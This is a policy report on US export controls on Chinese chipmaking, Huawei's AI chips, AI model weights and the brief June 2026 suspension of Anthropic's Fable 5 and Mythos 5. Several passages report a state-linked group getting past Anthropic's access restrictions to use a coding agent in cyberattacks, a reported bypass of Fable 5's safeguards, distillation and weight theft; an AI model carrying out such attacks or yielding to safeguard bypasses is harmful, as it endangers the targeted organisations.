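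Many Chinese companies want SMIC's limited advanced capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat this shortage as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. 3DTested, a technology website, gives projections that the capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

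SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with this technology. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another chipmaker. TrendForce reported in 2026 that officials were pressing Hua Hong to expand into advanced production. Sanctioning one company has less effect once others know its process.

### Huawei's AI chips and the memory shortage

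Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, each far more powerful. The best Ascend does AI calculations about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of about 23 million, so Huawei's total will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, it would be 6 percent.

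The shortage of memory also affects which chips Huawei makes. The table gives Epoch AI's middle estimates for 2026.

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, unstacked memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. Only 16 percent use Chinese HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei had ten times as much usable smuggled HBM as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

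A rough calculation supports Epoch AI's view that memory limits Huawei more than SMIC's capacity does. At a 30 percent yield, a wafer gives about 24 of the older, larger dies, enough for 12 chips. All 1.5 million chips would then need 125,000 wafers, about a sixth of what SMIC could process in a year at 60,000 a month. SMIC needs the rest for phone chips and other designers' orders, so its capacity can still limit Huawei's smaller competitors more than memory does.

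Chinese memory is improving. CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory, announced mass production of its fifth generation in September, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT's memory in some of Huawei's most expensive phones and Samsung's in others. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make, and Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the leaders. It expects the gap in usable HBM between Nvidia and Huawei to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. The main limit would then be the weakness of Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI expects to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

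To make up for weak chips, Huawei connects more of them, putting 384 in one system where Nvidia puts 72 in a rack. It also plans to stack processor dies, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030. According to Ma, Huawei has brought its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei sets these dates itself, and we can infer little from them about how many chips it can produce.

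### Home-made lithography machines

Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters in July that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state company, had begun to produce immersion DUV machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* had reported this a day earlier without naming the company. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines a year. Potkin's source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. According to Tom's Hardware, suppliers in Japan still make many of its critical parts, and delays in getting them limited output in 2026.

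Nobody has published how many wafers an hour the Chinese machine can process or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. Aishengna was joined by engineers from an earlier Chinese project, whose machine the *Financial Times* had compared to a 2008 ASML model. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that making a few such machines is different from making ones that run reliably over thousands of wafers.

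Official claims have a mixed record. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state lithography company, announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023 that no factory has put into use. The most advanced machine it sells is a 90-nanometre one. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim that Chinese suppliers provide over 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-printing machines. A high share of local parts reduces China's exposure to new controls, but does not show how well the machines work.

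Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet printed a chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. One difficulty is the power of the light source, because brighter light prints more wafers an hour. ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts, while a group in Harbin has reached about 100. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a third effort, by the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, which hopes for mass production in three to five years.

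Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that outside experts doubt China will have a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements of progress may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are useless. ASML delivered its first research EUV machines in 2006, and chips made with EUV reached shops in 2019. At that pace, China's 2025 prototype would lead to chips in shops around 2038. China should be faster, since it knows that the method works and former ASML engineers helped to build its prototype.

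### Did the controls create the rival?

China launched its largest programme to build up its own chip industry in 2014 and 2015, years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. The goal was for Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent. Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of the home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened.

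*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls led Chinese chip buyers to switch to local suppliers, which subsidies had not done. The buyers had resisted official pressure to buy local for decades because foreign products were better, but the controls meant that a foreign supplier might be cut off at any time. Steady customers give a toolmaker money and the chance to find faults in its tools in a working factory.

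Chinese companies' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. They supply over 40 percent of etching and film-deposition machines and 25 percent of measuring equipment, but only 18 percent of lithography machines, and most of those are for older chips or for packaging. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, was the fifth largest in the world by 2025 sales.

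Subsidies had little effect on this share for about seven years, and it rose quickly after 2022, which supports the argument. But at the same time, the Chinese government moved from encouragement to orders. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It has told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and since the end of 2025 it has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The government would not have needed so many orders if fear of American controls had been enough to persuade buyers. The equipment rule came too late to explain most of the rise to 35 percent, though companies may have anticipated it.

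CSIS also cites a 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022 as following the controls. This is weak evidence of their effect, because they began in October and could have affected less than three months of that year's output. Demand for phones and computers was also already falling worldwide.

CSIS is probably right about the direction of the effect. The controls helped China's toolmakers win customers they had struggled to attract, although China's effort to build its own industry began earlier. Many of those gains were in equipment for older chips, most of which China could still buy abroad, so fear of future restrictions apparently drove much of the change. Industry observers quoted by Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, call the shift irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. They were speaking to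 a state newspaper, which has an interest in printing that view, but Beijing's cool response to the H200 is consistent with it. SMIC earned a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8 percent of sales in China.

### What it has cost foreign toolmakers

Foreign toolmakers have lost some sales, but they are not yet in trouble. China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2024, 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. Some of that fall was inevitable, because Chinese factories had bought heavily in 2024, when the country spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment. ASML still raised its sales forecast for the year in July, to between €43 billion and €45 billion, because of demand elsewhere. The American company Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue this fiscal year, a small part of its total sales, which were about $28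 billion in 2025.

For a 2025 study, CSIS asked American toolmakers about Chinese customers who were redesigning their production lines to avoid American machines. Many companies said their Chinese sales were still growing, but much more slowly than they would have without the redesigns. As with the satellite makers, these are the companies' own estimates.

Investors take the longer-term risk seriously. ASML's shares fell 8 percent on the day of the first report about Aishengna, erasing about $44 billion in market value over five unproven machines. ASML has not yet suffered the loss of research money that critics warn about, because the AI boom has more than made up for lost business in China, though that might not hold in a downturn.

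### A ban on servicing

American lawmakers want to use the remaining chokepoints before they weaken. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would push allied governments to control exports of chipmaking equipment to all of China and to refuse licences for servicing machines at listed factories. According to Tom's Hardware, it would ban all sales of immersion machines to five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to comply. Van Gerven notes that the United States could act alone if they did not.

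A servicing ban could hurt more than a sales ban, because SMIC makes its most advanced chips on ASML machines it already owns. Chinese factories have prepared by finding other engineers and spare parts, so their output might decline slowly instead of stopping. The bill would also help Aishengna most, because its machines would become the only legal alternative for those five companies.

In July, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) posted an article describing the MATCH Act as one of three export-control bills that senators wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three such bills, apparently the same ones. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

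### Delay and substitution so far

The checks drawn from the older cases suggest that controls will delay China for a long time in lithography but only briefly in most other equipment. One company makes every EUV lithography machine, and engineers take many years to learn the skills involved. Several companies supply etching and film deposition equipment, and Chinese companies have already mastered much of the work. China's older machines may be good enough to make chips for weapons, phones and much everyday AI, but not to match the best AI chips.

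SMIC's progress gives a rough measure of the delay. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and 5-nanometre chips in 2020. SMIC reached 7 nanometres in 2022, four years after TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 in an AI chip due in late 2028. That would put SMIC eight years behind, though it might use N+4 in phone chips sooner.

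Estimating the delay from this growing lag means guessing how fast SMIC would have moved with EUV machines. It ordered one in 2018 but never received it. TSMC took two years to go from 7 to 5 nanometres, and Intel took about four for a similar step. At those speeds, SMIC might have reached 5 nanometres between 2024 and 2026, so the refusal of EUV has delayed it by something like two to four years. That is longer than the few months the chip controls seem to have added to the gap between AI models, but the effect took longer to appear.

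China's substitution of domestic products outweighs the delay caused by export controls in older chips and most equipment, but not in AI chips, HBM and lithography. Tom's Hardware suggests three signs that would show Chinese lithography is catching up.

- A factory such as SMIC publishes the speed and yield of wafers made on an Aishengna machine.
- Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027.
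- The Shenzhen EUV prototype prints its first wafer before 2028.

Huawei's output after its foreign memory runs out would be equally informative. If it is still about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028, the controls on HBM and equipment are working. If it passes 10 percent without smuggled parts, Epoch AI has underestimated Chinese industry. A sign of backfire would be Chinese companies selling chipmaking machines to factories in third countries that now buy from ASML and Applied Materials.

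## AI model weights and access to running models

Officials can at least count chips and chipmaking machines, but a finished AI model is a computer file. Most people who use a model never receive the file. They send questions over the internet to the company that runs the model, and its computers return answers. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule to control the files, but dropped it two days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it issued an order to control access to models running on companies' computers, and cancelled it after 18 days.

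### Files, answers and know-how

A government can try to restrict a model's weights, remote use of a model that its maker runs, or the knowledge of how to train one. Each gives a rival something different and can escape control in a different way.

| What the control covers | What a rival gains from a leak | Main ways it leaks | Can the maker undo a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Theft, or publication by the maker | No |
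| Remote use | Answers, while access lasts | False identities, and training a new model on the answers | It can close the account but not recall the answers |
| Training know-how | The ability to build similar models, given enough chips | Staff who move, and published research | No |

Model weights are small enough to steal. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about six hours. Developers therefore have to protect the file themselves, by limiting which people and machines can reach it and watching for large transfers. Export law adds little except a penalty after the theft, which is also what a National Academies panel concluded about Soviet espionage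 in 1987.

The best-known leak of model weights happened in early 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and, within about a week, someone posted them for anyone to download. Intelligence services may also have stolen weights, but they would keep quiet about it, so outsiders cannot say how often this has happened.

Controls on remote access fail when a barred user pretends to be someone else. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so the group had got past the company's restrictions. But Anthropic detected the campaign because it could monitor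 the computers running the model, which it could not have done if the group had been running a stolen copy.

Remote use can also help a rival build its own model. In a method called distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights, but the developer still needs chips and a decent model to start from. At a hypothetical price of $30 per million words, collecting a million answers of 1,500 words each would cost $45,000. Many ordinary business customers might spend that much, so the bill alone would not reveal the distillation.

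Know-how is probably the hardest of the three to contain. The deemed-export rules do not cover published research, and no export rule can remove what a researcher already knows. Gernot Zippe brought the Soviet centrifuge design to the West from memory, and former ASML engineers helped build China's EUV prototype.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was the first American export control written specifically for model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 such operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about four months.

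The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan, could obtain advanced chips with few limits and hold controlled weights abroad if they met security conditions. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced quotas on chips, and officials would by default refuse them licences for weights. The basic quota for each country was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. China and the other countries under American arms embargoes were to get neither advanced chips nor controlled weights.

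The Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to close some gaps in advance. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* used a version of the foreign direct product rule to extend American jurisdiction to some weights produced in data centres abroad. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a warning to American cloud companies about customers that are US subsidiaries of foreign firms. Such a subsidiary could have a model trained in the United States and then ask for the weights.

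The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since buyers who were denied one could download something better. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that because of these exclusions the control covered only a narrow class of models. The exclusions also meant that a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing a model more capable than the best open-weight one.

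The Bureau of Industry and Security had given companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau, by then under President Trump, announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". But it did not complete the legal steps to rescind the rule, so the control on weights stayed in the regulations for 18 months without anyone applying it.

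The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip rule issued that November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025. Morrison Foerster confirms that it deletes the control list entry for model weights. A few parts of the 2025 rule survive, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States therefore no longer has a standing rule aimed at weights, and nobody can say whether the rescinded one would have delayed anyone.

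### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model with strong hacking abilities. It offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against using those abilities, and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order on examining the most advanced models before release. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes federal vetting of up to a month as mandatory, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the arrangement as voluntary.

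On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave either of two AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

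Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from a Washington think tank, explains why users are hard to separate. Officials can check on an exported machine by looking up its serial number and visiting the site where it is supposed to be, but a customer of a hosted model is an account with an email address. The company does not ask for the customer's nationality, the customer can easily disguise his location, and an American can pass the answers on to anyone.

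On 26 June Lutnick allowed some access to Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

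### The government's reasons and the company's reply

In his first letter, Lutnick named a risk but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* adds a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. These accounts are compatible, since a flaw in the safeguards matters more if a foreign intelligence service can use the model, but the government did not publish its evidence.

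Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company said it had seen only a narrow technique, which had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It said no developer could yet make perfect safeguards, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt the release of new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and outsiders could not check its account either.

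Anthropic's critics were less sympathetic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus on the company's warnings about its own products: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Other observers suspected that the government held a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier earlier that year after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A grudge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also had to put a new model through government reviews that month, a process it called unsustainable.

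### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent companies private letters requiring a licence for particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually naming the buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter that covered every foreigner in the world was new, and so was the idea that a company exports something when its model answers a foreigner's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether this counts as an export.

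Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She points out that the rules have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Lawfare offers a more specific argument. The regulations define technology broadly, as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the control list includes some items for cyberattacks. A model's answer that tells a foreigner how to build such an item might therefore count as an export.

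That argument applies to only some answers. If a user in Toronto asks the model to summarise a contract, the reply contains nothing about a controlled item. A ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the maker cannot filter out the dangerous answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether such filtering was possible.

Mayer Brown's lawyers have several other doubts about the order. It contradicted the department's earlier opinions on remote use, which had also kept chip rental legal. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to the whole world.

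Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew it within days, before the courts could settle the question. Similarly, in the encryption dispute of the 1990s, the government changed its rules before a larger panel of appeal judges could rehear the Bernstein case. Members of Congress had written to the department on 18 June to warn about the precedent. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Representative Liccardo, argues that the order could affect developers, researchers, users and investors throughout the industry.

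The department has not repeated the claim in a general rule. Even its November 2026 rule on renting requires a licence for the chips, not for the computing. The courts have not decided whether weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the answer is unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights.

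### Who lost access

The order had little direct effect on China but a large effect on everyone else. Anthropic already did not serve China or Russia, and in September 2025 it had also barred majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so Chinese or Russian intelligence officers using the models were already hiding their identities. If Anthropic had been able to block only customers who admitted to being foreign, the order would have cut off honest users in London but not the spies. The shutdown did cut off the spies, but only by cutting off American users as well.

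Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, had no contractual remedy. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government favoured exporting advanced chips to China. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work in Britain, recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their efforts with neighbours. These measures were no cheaper or easier than renting an American model, but the order gave those countries' governments a reason to consider them.

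The parallel with GPS, which Europe and China answered by building their own systems, holds only up to a point. A navigation system works once enough satellites are in orbit, but a leading AI model is out of date within a year, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training one rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They also estimate that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for advanced AI. Most countries that fear losing American models cannot build equivalents, but they can download Chinese ones.

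Chinese developers did nothing to create that opening. Moonshot released Kimi K3 16 days after the order ended, too soon to be a response, since training such a model takes months. But it offered customers a model that no government could switch off once they had a copy. On the day of the order, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. This was a guess, made before anyone could have left because of the order, but it was plausible because the order shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of their own company's models.

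The November measures worried Chinese companies more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, published in the same month as the chip rule, reports that American officials and AI companies were clamping down on methods Chinese companies had long relied on. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their limits on training other models on their outputs, without banning it. The Chinese developer Z.AI might delay its next model from November to 2027, and Moonshot might go a year or more between major releases instead of six months. These are forecasts in a brief article, and even if they prove right, the effect of the output limits will be hard to separate from that of the chip shortage.

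### How far weights resemble encryption code

Anyone can copy model weights as easily as PGP, and an open-weight release cannot be recalled, just as Philip Zimmermann's program could not be once it reached a newsgroup. A closed model is much easier to keep from spreading than encryption software was. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, but no paper contains a model's weights, and producing new ones takes months on thousands of chips. Only a few companies hold the most valuable weights, and they have a commercial reason to guard them. Web browsers were also concentrated in a few companies, and controls on those companies delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption for years. But one insider could still leak the weights, as happened with Urenco's centrifuge designs.

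Stolen weights are of limited use without chips to run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running a single copy of a 2.8-terabyte model takes at least 35 of them. At about $30,000 each, they would cost roughly $1 million. An intelligence agency can afford that and, judging by the smuggling estimates, could probably get the chips. A company serving a hundred million customers would need many thousands, so chip controls reduce the commercial value of stolen weights much more than their value to an intelligence agency that wants one good hacking tool.

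Chinese developers trail the best public American models by only some months, so withholding an American model probably delays them by no more than the months they need to match it. Such controls can also do severe harm to friendly countries. The June order applied to all of Anthropic's customers abroad, whereas the 1999 satellite rules at least let allies apply for licences through an established system.

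### What open-weight models leave to control

Withholding a closed model achieves nothing if an open-weight model can do the same thing, so the remaining effect of a control depends on the gap between the best closed and open models. On 23 July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a test of Kimi K3 that measures this gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

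| Test | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| 41 tasks on recent flaws in a web browser component: tasks in which the model gained full control | 0 | About 20 |
| Simulated attack on a company network: average progress through 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| The same attack: complete successes in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

On the hardest tasks, the closed models could still do things that no open-weight model could, so a control on them would have denied hostile users a real capability. But the gap closes quickly. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a simulated attack on a company from start to end. Four months later an open-weight model completed one, though the two simulations may not have been comparable.

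For someone with bad intentions, the practical gap is probably narrower than the gap in scores. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards and monitoring. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and nobody can monitor a copy that runs on a user's own computers.

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in October, perfect control of the closed model would delay a barred user by nine months. Those months could matter a great deal if software companies used them to find and fix the flaws that the model can exploit. Organisations that run critical infrastructure get Mythos 5 before others for this reason, and the 26 June exemptions restored their early access. An order that lasts 18 days can delay users by at most 18 days.

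Another Just Security article concludes that export controls may buy time but can no longer decide who leads in AI, because open-weight releases spread the technology through developers on every continent. Another Lawfare article goes further and calls it a fallacy that denying AI to others keeps the United States ahead. Both are right that controls cannot hold back AI's general abilities for long. Their arguments apply less to a narrow, temporary control on the most dangerous abilities, where a delay of a few months may be all the government wants.

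American officials have also considered restricting the open-weight models themselves. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models, and that there were proposals to make companies liable for hosting them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits. Such measures might reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States, but anyone abroad who already has the files would keep them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a published model, the main remaining chokepoint is the supply of chips to run it at scale and to train its successor.
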